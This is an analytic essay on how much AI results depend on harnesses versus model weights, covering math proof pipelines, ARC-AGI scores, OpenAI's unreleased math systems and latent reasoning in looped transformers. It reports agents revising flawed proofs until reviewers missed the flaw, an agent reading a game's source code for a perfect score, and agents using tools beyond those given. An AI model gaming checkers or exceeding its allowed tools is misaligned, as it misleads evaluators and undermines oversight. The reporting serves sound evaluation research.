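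The attempts may not be independent either. An average success rate of 5% could mean a 5% chance on every problem, or certain success on one problem in twenty and no chance on the others. In the second case, 32 tries solve no more problems than one try. The Olympiad's sixth problem may have been one with no chance of success, since Huang and Yang's pipeline failed on it with all three base models they tried (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5).

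### Proofs without an answer key

Huang and Yang's pipeline starts with a prompt that asks for a rigorous proof and tells the model to say so if it can't find one. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 tokens for private reasoning in one query, and it nearly always used them all on the first draft. A second query gives it another 32,768 tokens to improve the draft. The checker then lists critical errors and gaps in the argument, the model revises its proof, and these steps repeat until the harness accepts or rejects the solution. The model has no web search, code execution or other tools, so the gain comes from test-time compute and the way the harness organises it.

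The baseline of 31.6% comes from MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions. MathArena had the model write 32 solutions to each problem and choose the best, which people then graded. The baseline therefore already included repeated attempts and selection, but not revision. Huang and Yang ran their pipeline "some number of times" for each problem, so it is unclear how much more computation they used. They offer the full proofs as evidence but report no outside grading. They put their score at 85.7%, although five complete solutions are worth 35 of the 42 marks, or 83.3%.

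Huang and Yang's first solutions to two of the problems used hints in the prompt, which suggested mathematical induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. It's much easier to choose such a hint after seeing a solution. They later removed the hints, changed nothing else and still got solutions, but used more computation. They conclude that the hints saved computation and added no new ability. That seems fair for these two problems, but with a fixed amount of computation, the same hints could determine whether the model solves a problem.

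Contamination, the presence of test problems in a model's training data, is less of a worry for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, which came out before the Olympiad, than for GPT-5, which came out afterwards. Huang and Yang argue that the comparison remains fair because contamination would also have raised GPT-5's baseline. This assumes that it would raise both scores equally, but a partly memorized solution might help a model much more when it can revise its work many times than when it has only one attempt.

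The best evidence that the pipeline helps comes from a different competition. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after Huang and Yang released the code. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human participants. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7%, which would have placed 92nd. The problems were new and outsiders ran the test, so neither hints nor contamination can easily explain the gain.

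Google's system also relies on models to criticise one another's proofs. One agent coordinates the project and divides it into parallel lines of work, in which other agents search the literature, write programs and attempt proofs, and reviewers look for mistakes. Zheng and colleagues report that agents sometimes revised a flawed argument until the reviewers could no longer find the flaw. The calculation above used a constant 5% error rate for the checker, but revising an answer to satisfy the checker can raise that rate. In other cases the agents and reviewers never agreed, and their exchanges contained more and more invented reasoning.

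The system still solved 23 of 48 FrontierMath problems, a record at the time. Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers itself, and the developers didn't see them. Three of the 23 were problems that no system had solved before, though it missed two that others had solved.

It is less clear how much of the rise from 19% to 48% is due to the harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 19% in Epoch's standard harness, which provides Python but limits the number of tokens. The co-mathematician had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, and some of its agents could call Gemini Deep Think, a stronger reasoning system. Access to Deep Think probably isn't the whole explanation, because on Google's own set of 100 research problems the co-mathematician beat a single call to either Deep Think or Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a tiling problem, the co-mathematician turned the core of the problem into a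 logic puzzle that an existing program could solve, while the other two attempted a much harder theoretical argument.

### Choosing among answers that disagree

Land's system generates up to 29 candidate answers to each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Some come from a model given the grids as text, some from a model given them as images, and others from programs that a model writes. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then judge the candidates. Each copy processes all the candidates' reasoning and picks a first and a second choice. These choices earn points, and the system submits the two grids with the most points because the test allows two guesses.

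Many of the candidates make the same mistake. On one puzzle, 12 agreed on one wrong grid, eight agreed on another, and only one candidate was right. The judges picked the right one, although a majority vote would have rejected it. Land credits this kind of judging with seven more correct answers than a vote would have produced across 167 test grids from the public tasks.

The judges also missed correct answers among the candidates. At least one candidate was right for 144 of the 167 grids (86%), but the system solved only 128 (77%). For one of those 128, no candidate was right, and the judges assembled the answer from several flawed attempts. Better selection could therefore have solved 17 more grids without improving the models that produced the candidates.

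ARC Prize ran the system on tasks that Land hadn't seen and confirmed a score of 72.9%, at $38.99 a task. GPT-5.2 alone scored 52.9% at $1.90 a task, so the system scored 20 points higher but cost about 20 times as much. Some of that cost was waste. In Land's own run on the public tasks, which cost $19.69 each, 84% of the requests to GPT-5.2 failed, and he suspects that the official run had at least as much trouble. But spending more isn't enough by itself. GPT-5.2 Pro cost $15.72 a task and scored 54.2%, only 1.3 points more than GPT-5.2.

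Land's abstract also compares the system with Gemini 3 Pro, which it describes as a standalone model scoring 54.0%. His table attributes that score to a refinement system made by the company Poetiq. A reader who relied on the abstract would think the model achieved the score without another team's harness.

A single model overtook all of these systems within months. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a score of 90.4% for that model on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026. Land had written that the advantage of a fixed ensemble would probably shrink as base models improved. A harness built around the models on sale can produce a 20-point lead over them, but the next generation of weights can easily add that much too. An outsider trying to explain an unreleased model's score should therefore consider that either could be responsible.

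### Near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3

NVIDIA says that its 100% covers only the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, also reports on 25 games, but compares its result with ARC Prize's official 30.16% for Claude Opus 5, which comes from the Semi-Private games. In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) used ARC Prize's results for individual games to calculate that the same model scored 40.68% on the public set. Measured against that score, the gain is about 59 points, not 70. NVIDIA's introduction describes its system as taking Opus 5 from 30% to 100%, although NVIDIA warns further down that the difference doesn't measure the system's contribution.

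Both teams gave the model much more to work with than ARC Prize does. The Strands harness saves the history of the game to a file, and the model can search it, run shell commands and write scripts. The model wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. The design comes from *PRO-LONG* (2026), which compared the same coding agent with and without the saved history. The agent scored 18.0 points higher with it. NVIDIA's system, AVO, is a coding agent first used to speed up programs for graphics chips. It has a memory that keeps information after it leaves the context window, and a supervisor that redirects the main agent when it gets stuck.

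NVIDIA cites the official scorecard for its ARC-AGI-3 result, but a scorecard confirms only that a sequence of moves earned the score. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) reports that NVIDIA has published neither its system's code nor records of its runs. Strands has published its code but names no outside verifier, and *Kepler* lists its entry as still pending on the community leaderboard.

Wu also scored 100% on the public games with Opus 5, but gives several reasons to be cautious about such scores. In Wu's system, the agent can explore a game at length and write down a solution, which the harness then plays without the model. The score counts only the moves in that final run. ARC Prize's procedure counts the exploration moves too, and limits how many moves a model can make on each level. Many teams have developed their harnesses on the same 25 public games, and nobody outside the companies can rule out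 that the games were in the models' training data.

In one of Wu's runs, an agent got a perfect score on a game by finding and reading all 2,172 lines of the game's source code. Without the code, it scored 46.91%. Wu then tried to measure the harness's effect on the score by giving six agents only basic tools, but all six found the full set on the disk and used it. Wu says the effect therefore remains unmeasured.

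Wu cites another entrant who scored 96.2% with Opus 5, using an unmodified Claude Code and an 11-line prompt. Most of Opus 5's gain over ARC Prize's harness may therefore come from the memory and tools that any good coding agent provides. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% with the same set-up, so the choice of model still made a difference of 22.5 points.

Han and colleagues built their own harness for GPT-5.6 Sol one part at a time. Replacing text with images raised the score from 13.33% to 47.32%, and looser limits on moves and time raised it to 51.66%. A continuous conversation with compaction brought it to 65.82%, and a pair of note files to 70.05%. Letting the model look back at stored images raised it to 94.10%, and exact colour readings to 99.00%. However, replacing the images with text in the finished harness left the score about the same. Images had added 34 points at the start, so here too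 the credit each change gets depends on the order of the changes.

These scores can't show that Opus 5 matches GPT-6 Astra, because Astra scored 99.9% on games that weren't public. To test whether they match, ARC Prize would have to run one of these harnesses on the Semi-Private set, as it did with Land's system on the hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

### Unequal budgets and hindsight

A harness that makes many calls should face a baseline that can spend as much. If c stands for the amount of computation, its contribution is

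S(r, new harness, c) − S(r, plain harness, c).

None of the five comparisons holds c fixed. MathArena's best-of-32 baseline comes closest, because it also gave the plain model many attempts.

Budgets also matter when comparing outsiders' results with the laboratory's. Suppose an unreleased model solves a problem half the time, and a public model solves it once in 100 attempts. With a perfect checker, the public model needs about 69 attempts to have the same chance. An outsider who pays for those attempts and succeeds has proved that the secret weights weren't necessary. But the weights still reduced the computation needed for that problem by a factor of 69, which could decide whether anyone can afford to work on thousands of such problems.

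People who rebuild a result also benefit from the laboratory's announcement, because they know a solution exists and can keep trying until they find one. An outsider who repeats one of the 372 solutions OpenAI claimed for its internal mathematics system avoids the thousands of problems the system made no progress on. Once the proof is public, a model may also find it through a web search or learn it in training. A fairer rebuild would start from the full list of problems and use a model that was trained before the announcement and has no web access.

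### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

A 2026 dispute about Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic kept from general release, also centres on hindsight. Anthropic said the model was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Critics replied that small models with public weights could do much the same in a good harness. As evidence, they showed such models code containing flaws that Mythos had found, and reported that the models recognised them.

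The main objection is that showing a model the relevant code removes the hardest part of the job, which is finding a few faulty lines in a very large program. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions is flawed, and a small model flags 90% of flawed functions and 5% of sound ones. The model looks nearly as good as an expert if it sees only the flawed function. If it goes through the whole program, it flags about 500 sound functions and probably the flawed one. Testing it on the flawed function alone can't distinguish it from a model that would have found the flaw unaided.

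The critics reasonably answer that searching is the harness's job. Small models are cheap enough to run on every function, and other software can check what they flag and discard most of the false alarms. But then the rebuild has to include that harness and start from the whole program. A fair comparison would give both systems the same programs and budget, with no hints about where to look. It would include repaired versions of the flawed code, to catch models that flag anything suspicious, and would count both confirmed flaws and false alarms.

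If small open models did well in such a test, the result would be stronger evidence than any of the five cases above, because no hidden part of a company's system could explain it.

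## What developers have said about unreleased mathematical systems

Outsiders depend on a laboratory's own description to learn how it got a result, and the fullest descriptions concern mathematics. Between July 2025 and 6 October 2026, OpenAI made six major announcements of mathematical results from models that the public couldn't use. It usually described a model reasoning in ordinary text, but in one case described about 10,000 agents exchanging millions of messages.

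Outsiders can check the proofs, so these claims are more credible than most announced test scores. But nearly every public figure for the number of agents, the number of attempts and the cost comes from OpenAI, either directly or through journalists.

### The Olympiad model and First Proof

OpenAI said in July 2025 that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*, the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without internet access or tools, and three former Olympiad winners independently graded its written proofs. OpenAI described it as a general-purpose reasoning model with no specific training for the Olympiad, and credited advances in reinforcement learning and heavy use of test-time compute. Sequoia Capital's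 *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, an interview with the three researchers on the project, attributes the breakthrough to letting the model think for hours instead of seconds.

OpenAI published proofs but little about the system that produced them. Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies' claims, asked how the system's architecture differed from its predecessors' and how much each problem had cost. The Decoder reports that OpenAI did not disclose those details. The blogger Simon Willison quotes an OpenAI researcher who credited "recently developed techniques", which could mean anything from a training method to a new way of running many copies of the model.

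The time limit restricts how long any one chain of thought can run, but not how many copies of the model run side by side. A hundred copies working through both sessions would use 900 hours of model time. The Decoder mentions hints of a multi-agent system, so OpenAI may have run several copies at once. Nobody outside the company could test this, because OpenAI had no plans to release a model with this level of mathematical ability for several months, as the researcher Alexander Wei said in a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*.

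OpenAI was more open about First Proof, a February 2026 challenge with ten research problems that experts had solved without publishing their solutions. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten while the model was still in training. OpenAI judged at least five of the model's proofs likely to be correct. It initially thought the proof for Problem 2 was also likely to be correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians.

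People sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After hearing from experts, they asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also arranged exchanges between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style, and for some problems they chose the best of a few attempts. OpenAI admitted that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. Its post does not give the total number of attempts or the total amount of computation.

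James Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that the model could solve two of the problems at the start and at least three more as training went on. Better weights, more attempts or better suggestions could each explain the later successes. Training changed the weights while the problems stayed the same, but as the days passed, the people prompting the model also had more attempts to choose from and more earlier work to draw suggestions from.

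OpenAI soon wanted to take people out of the process. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* reports that, after a "chaotic sprint", the company believed a simple prompting strategy could now handle challenges of this kind. The harness or the model would then do some of the work that people had done by hand.

### The unit-distance proof and ten results from Astra

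In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved a problem Paul Erdős posed in 1946, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, as n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n increases. The model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians, and nine of them signed a 19-page companion paper.

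OpenAI (2026) credited the proof to a new general-purpose reasoning model. It said the model was not trained specifically for mathematics, scaffolded to search through proof strategies, or aimed at this problem. Of the six accounts, this one gives the least credit to the surrounding software. But a model without that kind of scaffolding could still make many attempts in parallel. OpenAI found the proof while testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, and did not say in its announcement how many problems the collection contained.

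After verifying the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solved the problem with different amounts of test-time compute, a step that none of its other five accounts describes. This gives success rates instead of a single success, and shows how they vary with compute on the same problem. These rates can't represent the rest of the collection, because OpenAI chose this problem after a model had solved it. But if laboratories routinely reported such measurements, outsiders would know much more about how the laboratories' results depend on compute.

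The next announcement, at the start of August, covered ten results from an internal version of Astra. They include new limits on how densely spheres can be packed in high dimensions and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a longstanding claim in group theory. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people and the model prepared the manuscripts together. The model then translated each argument into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. noze reports that the Lean files were marked "agent-reviewed" and that peer review had not begun.

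OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find the solutions at roughly $2,000 in total, or about $200 a problem, at its GPT-5.6 Sol prices. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, instead takes the $2,000 as the cost of each result. On either reading, the figure seems to cover only the problems the model solved. Willison points out that OpenAI gave no number for problems on which it spent money without reaching a solution.

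He also wanted the prompts, which OpenAI hadn't published. OpenAI kept the model's original reasoning private too, and instead published a narration in which the model reconstructs how it arrived at each proof. Such a narration is poor evidence about the system because it may leave out dead ends, repeated attempts or the work of other agents. The Decoder had reported that OpenAI stressed Astra's ability to coordinate agents, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether these ten proofs needed that ability.

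### Navier–Stokes, step by step

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems asks whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The official formulation has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the flow stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof of C and D, according to which a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest can lead to a singularity, where the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time.

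OpenAI had begun training the model behind the proof on 28 August, and described it as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that two Millennium Prize problems had fallen, and they set the model to work on all the open ones. From OpenAI's account, the effort went like this:

1. The researchers divided agents running the internal model into groups of various sizes. Agents could send messages within their group, run code and read a cached version of the internet.
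2. Different groups got different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups worked on A and B and others on C and D.
3. The researchers also set some easier problems. On one of these, nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours and showed that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can develop a singularity without an outside force.
4. This made Navier–Stokes look like the most promising target. The researchers moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
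5. When a further trained version of the model became available, the researchers switched the agents to it.
6. After the groups had explored different approaches for some time, the researchers used Codex to merge the most useful insights from each group, and used these in follow-up prompts.
7. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received such guidance reached a proof, 88 hours after the first agents started.
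8. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise and verify the result in Lean.

In this account, people directed the computation by choosing the versions, recognising the value of the Euler result, moving the agents and running the merging step. OpenAI calls the proof the product of an internal system, while the summary of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits "Mathematicians at OpenAI". The account doesn't mention anyone contributing a mathematical idea of their own to the agents, but the choice of what to pass from one group to another could matter a great deal. OpenAI offered to show its prompts to two mathematicians with a competing result, which is more access than the public got.

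Those mathematicians were Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They were the source of the rumour, although they had solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. Business Today's *OpenAI says it cracked 90 year old, Navier Stokes maths problem* reports that they had used AI models including OpenAI's Codex, and that Buckmaster worried that information from those sessions had influenced OpenAI's work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. The company thinks it's unlikely, but can't rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Any such help would have entered through the weights, so it wouldn't appear even in a complete log of the agents' messages.

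### What 10,000 agents wrote

OpenAI estimates that the agents wrote about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents worked for all 88 hours, each wrote on average

130,000,000,000 / (10,000 × 88 × 3,600) ≈ 41 tokens per second.

This is a rough figure. The token count may include groups that worked on other versions of the problem. "On the order of 10,000" could mean 5,000 or 20,000, which would put the rate at about 82 or 21. The group may also have grown during the week as the researchers moved agents into it. If agents spent time waiting for programs to run, they would have written faster in between. The rate doesn't measure how much computation went into each token, so it can't show whether the network repeats its layers.

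On the same assumptions, each agent wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or about one every 20 minutes and one per 48,000 tokens. Unless the messages were extremely long, the agents used most of their tokens for their own work rather than for talking to each other. A few messages could still have been decisive if they told thousands of agents which approach had started to work.

The effort took 880,000 agent-hours, about a century of work for a single agent. The Euler result took about 5,000 agent-hours. On a call with reporters, OpenAI executives said solving Navier–Stokes cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

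OpenAI counted about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems it tried that week, which leaves about 170 billion for problems other than Navier–Stokes. That work produced the Euler result but no announced solution to another Millennium problem.

### One prompt and three hours

The October release came from a much simpler procedure. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the 722 manuscripts to an internal frontier model, for which it links to the Navier–Stokes announcement. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, published in September, says that the Navier–Stokes model had solved more than 100 other open problems.

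The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of OpenAI's results followed one fixed procedure and took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. In *New Math from OpenAI*, Zvi (2026) quotes a line of the prompt that tells the model to produce a full solution even if the problem is open.

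Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate very roughly in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that three hours of ChatGPT Pro uses 1 to 20 million tokens and costs $100 to $1,000. The table lists this estimate alongside OpenAI's figures for its other recent results.

| Work | Agents | Time | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Astra results, August | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | About $2,000 for all ten |
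| Euler equations, September | Nearly 100 | About 50 hours | Not stated separately | Not stated separately |
| Navier–Stokes, September | About 10,000 | 88 hours | About 130 billion | Millions of dollars |
| Average October result | One, in nearly all cases | About 3 hours of ChatGPT Pro computation | 1 to 20 million (estimate) | $100 to $1,000 (estimate) |

Leech and colleagues conclude that an average of three hours per result rules out swarms of 10,000 agents. The arithmetic supports this, since 372 results at three hours each need 1,116 hours of ChatGPT Pro, and a single effort on the scale of Navier–Stokes would probably use far more. However, the average is consistent with using a handful of agents on some problems. The figure also measures computation in hours of ChatGPT Pro, a product whose inner workings OpenAI controls, so it doesn't describe the system that produced the results.

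If a typical October result took 1 to 20 million tokens, as estimated, then each Navier–Stokes agent, at 13 million tokens, wrote about as much as the model did for one of those results. The Navier–Stokes system would then resemble 10,000 October runs operating at once, with messages passing between them and people redirecting the system as a whole.

Two of the most important October results didn't come from the standard procedure. One rules out zeros of the Riemann zeta function in a strip where the Riemann hypothesis predicts none, and the other proves a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Because the zeta result was an exception, Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours, which is a reasonable guess.

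### The problems that gave no result

Unlike the earlier announcements, the October release came with a rough number of problems attempted, about 4,000. OpenAI published results on 372 of them, or 9.3%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classified 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems attempted.

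This figure may understate the model's success rate. OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, so the model may have solved other problems. Leech and colleagues also mention a 45% rate from an earlier announcement. The two figures may both be correct, since a success rate depends on which problems are on the list, but outsiders can't compare the lists. OpenAI released no data on which problems the model failed to solve, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

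Failed attempts also add to the computation needed per result. If every problem gets an amount of computation c, and a share q of them yields a result, each result takes c/q on average. If c is three hours of ChatGPT Pro and q is 9.3%, that is about 32 hours. It would be about 62 hours if the model worked twice as long on problems it couldn't solve. Still, the whole evaluation may have used less computation than the work on Navier–Stokes. At 1 to 20 million tokens each, 4,000 problems would take 4 to 80 billion tokens.

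The missing number of problems tried matters more for the ten Astra results. Ten successes out of 20 problems would mean that the model could solve a good share of what it tried, while ten out of 1,000 would mean that OpenAI had searched widely for the few problems the model could solve. Readers can't tell from the proofs alone how much of the achievement to credit to the model and how much to the number of problems it tried.

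Selection would also distort a later comparison with public models. Zvi quotes a user who says agents running Claude Opus 5.5, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved some of the 372 problems, and who wonders how many needed the internal model. Testing Astra on all 372 would be biased against it, because these are the problems the internal model solved. If the two models were equally good and each solved a random 9.3% of the 4,000 problems, Astra would solve only about 35 of the 372 and look less than a tenth as capable.

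### Corrections and outside review

Errors turned up at once, and on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Zvi notes that the withdrawn papers had no Lean proofs. At launch, 127 of the 372 problems had Lean code, and within days about 156 (42%) did.

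A Lean check guarantees that a formal proof establishes its formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement means the same as the original problem. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues reported that nobody had yet done this for the collection. The risk varies by result. The formal statement for the zeta function is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition, and an outsider has repeated the check. But the proof about Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions depends on two other new results from the same release that nobody had confirmed.

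Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and colleagues, who showed that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work doesn't match the argument in the company's paper. Hansen thinks the code probably does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

That reply bears on where the capability came from, because GPT-6 Astra, a model OpenAI had started to release, did the formalisation. If Astra departed from the paper's argument while writing the Lean code, it may have supplied some of the mathematics. That would mean the result depended on more than the internal model, but it wouldn't show that Astra could have solved the problem alone, since it would have had a finished proof to guide it.

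OpenAI disclosed less about a later result. On 26 October it announced that an unreleased model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound, which is the first half of another Millennium problem. OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the committee declared itself satisfied on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. The committee published the code, which is about a million lines long, but not the written proof, which its members don't claim to understand fully.

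In late November, 72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relayed a Financial Times interview with Dongryul Kim, a number theorist whose work the Hodge result had made easier. The proof had not yet passed review, and Kim didn't know whether anyone understood it.

On 20 November, Anthropic mathematician Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof-checkers the next day and found every step valid. The proof's length suggests a lot of computation, but outsiders can't tell from the code how many agents wrote it or how much Alpöge guided them.

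None of these reviews tested OpenAI's claims about its procedure. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that people should treat claims about a single agent solving problems in one go as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results. OpenAI says it is working towards a responsible release. It gave no date in October, and in November Mint still described the model behind the Yang–Mills proof as unreleased.

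The documentation is also thin. OpenAI hasn't named the October model, and it published summaries of the reasoning for only ten results. Leech and colleagues say it also published prompts for those ten, but International Business Times, citing Scientific American, says it published no prompts. OpenAI may have added them after the launch. It had consulted an advisory group of mathematicians on what to disclose, but according to Engadget it didn't follow all the group's suggestions.

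### The comparisons that are missing

OpenAI ran its new model with the agent system and solved Navier–Stokes. To separate the contributions of the model and the system, it would have had to run at least three other combinations. Let P(w, h) be the chance that weights w in system h solve the problem. For this problem, the dependence claim is that

P(internal, swarm) − P(internal, single agent) > P(Astra, swarm) − P(Astra, single agent).

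OpenAI reported one success for the first term and nothing about the other three. Even the first term is uncertain, because a system with a 5% chance of success will sometimes succeed on its first try.

If OpenAI had given the internal model the October procedure, with one agent and one prompt, a correct proof would have shown that the swarm wasn't necessary. The agent's failure would have shown very little, because it would have used about one ten-thousandth of the swarm's computation.

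A better control would spend the same 130 billion tokens on 10,000 agents that couldn't exchange messages or receive merged insights. If each had one chance in 10,000 of finding a proof, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

If each agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance, the probability that any would succeed would be about 10%. Coordination may therefore have contributed very little to the swarm's success or accounted for nearly all of it. OpenAI may already have some relevant evidence, since its groups varied in size. If it published how far the smaller groups got on Navier–Stokes, outsiders could make at least an informal comparison.

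Running Astra in the same agent system would test whether the new weights mattered. If Astra succeeded, that would show that the newer model wasn't needed and that the agent system, with enough computation, could make up for weaker weights. If Astra failed, that would suggest the new weights mattered, but it would also distort the measure of dependence. If Astra failed both alone and in the agent system, the right-hand side of the inequality would be zero, and any benefit to the internal model would make it look more dependent on the system. A problem too hard for Astra would hide what the system adds to it, just as the 100% ceiling on ARC-AGI-3 hid some of what reasoning might add.

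The agents finished the proof on a newer checkpoint than the one they started with, so even a full record of the effort wouldn't show how much of the progress came from the improved model and how much from merging insights and adding agents. OpenAI could separate these effects by restarting the final stage with the older checkpoint and the same prompts.

If OpenAI's description of the October results is accurate, the internal model solved hundreds of open problems with one agent and a modest amount of computation, so its mathematical ability doesn't generally depend on a swarm. The exceptional treatment of the zeta and Hodge results, together with Navier–Stokes, suggests that OpenAI used something more elaborate for the hardest problems. That pattern could appear with any model, released or not, because people have little reason to spend millions of dollars on problems that a single agent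 can solve.

If OpenAI releases the model, outsiders will be able to run a similar one-prompt procedure on new problems and measure the success rate. They could run Astra on the same problems for comparison. Testing the Navier–Stokes system would be much harder, because they would also need OpenAI's agent software, or a good imitation of it, and the money to run 10,000 agents for several days.

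## Testing what a model can do without writing its reasoning

A chain of thought is a partial record of how a model reached its answer. OpenAI could count and read the tokens its agents wrote while working on Navier–Stokes. The computation inside the network between tokens leaves no such record. If a lab found a way to do much more of the reasoning inside the network, its model would look unusually capable for the amount of text it wrote, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the lab had better weights or a new way of running them.

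Testers can look for such a change by stopping a model from writing its reasoning and measuring how hard a question it can still answer. Several groups tried this on GPT-6 Astra around its release in September 2026, when the press reported that OpenAI had built it as a looped transformer. Astra did far better than earlier models, but the tests don't show why.

### Running the same layers again

gpt-oss-120b passes each token through its 36 layers once. A looped transformer repeats some or all of its layers, by feeding the output of a later layer back into an earlier one, before it scores the possible next tokens. Kahn (2026), crediting The Information, wrote in Fortune that OpenAI had used this method for part of Astra.

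An old method for finding square roots shows how repeating a rule can improve an answer without adding anything to the rule. To find √2, take a guess x and replace it with (x + 2/x)/2. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, which is within 0.00001 of the right answer. The layers of a network form a vastly more complicated rule, and repeating it helps only if training has taught the network to use the extra passes. But the accounting is similar. If there are L layers with W weights each, and the network runs them all k times, then

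weights stored = L × W

weights applied to each token = k × L × W.

With two loops, the layers do about twice as much computation per token, while the weight file stays the same size.

Developers have a commercial reason to loop a model's layers, because weights take up scarce memory. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a forum post written the day after The Information's report, quotes an estimate that running a block of layers twice improves a model as much as giving it about 1.38 times as many weights. On that estimate, a looped model with 7.25 trillion weights would perform like an ordinary one with 10 trillion. It would need less memory but more computation. According to the post, researchers had long found that, for the same amount of computation, using N times as many weights improved a model more than looping it N times.

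Published looped models differ widely in how many loops they use. Huginn, with 3.5 billion weights, averaged 32 loops in training and could use 64 when answering. Ouro used four, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion weights, uses two. These figures come from a literature summary written by Anthropic's Fable model. The post's author hadn't read most of the papers, so some details may be wrong. All of these models are far smaller than leading commercial models, so they are a poor guide to how many loops would help Astra.

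### Counting the steps between pieces of text

Looping matters for reasoning because some calculations have to happen in order. For example, a network can't look up facts about a city before it has worked out which city the question is about. Opaque serial depth measures how long a chain of dependent steps can get without passing through readable text. Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the idea, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, has since defined it more specifically.

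The definition breaks a network's computation into elementary steps that each turn two 32-bit numbers into one. Steps that don't depend on each other's results can happen at the same time, so the definition counts only the longest chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but only three rounds, with four additions in the first, two in the second and one in the third. In general, adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds, where the brackets mean rounding up.

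A transformer layer consists largely of such sums. If d is the hidden size (the length of the list of numbers for each token), m the width inside the part that processes each position separately, h the size of one attention unit and S the number of tokens in the context, Redwood's approximation for L layers is

depth ≈ L × (3⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ m⌉ + ⌈log₂ h⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 8).

In a typical design m is 4d, which adds 2 to the logarithm of d, and h is about 128, whose logarithm is 7. The formula then simplifies to

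depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ hidden size⌉ + ⌈log₂ sequence length⌉ + 17).

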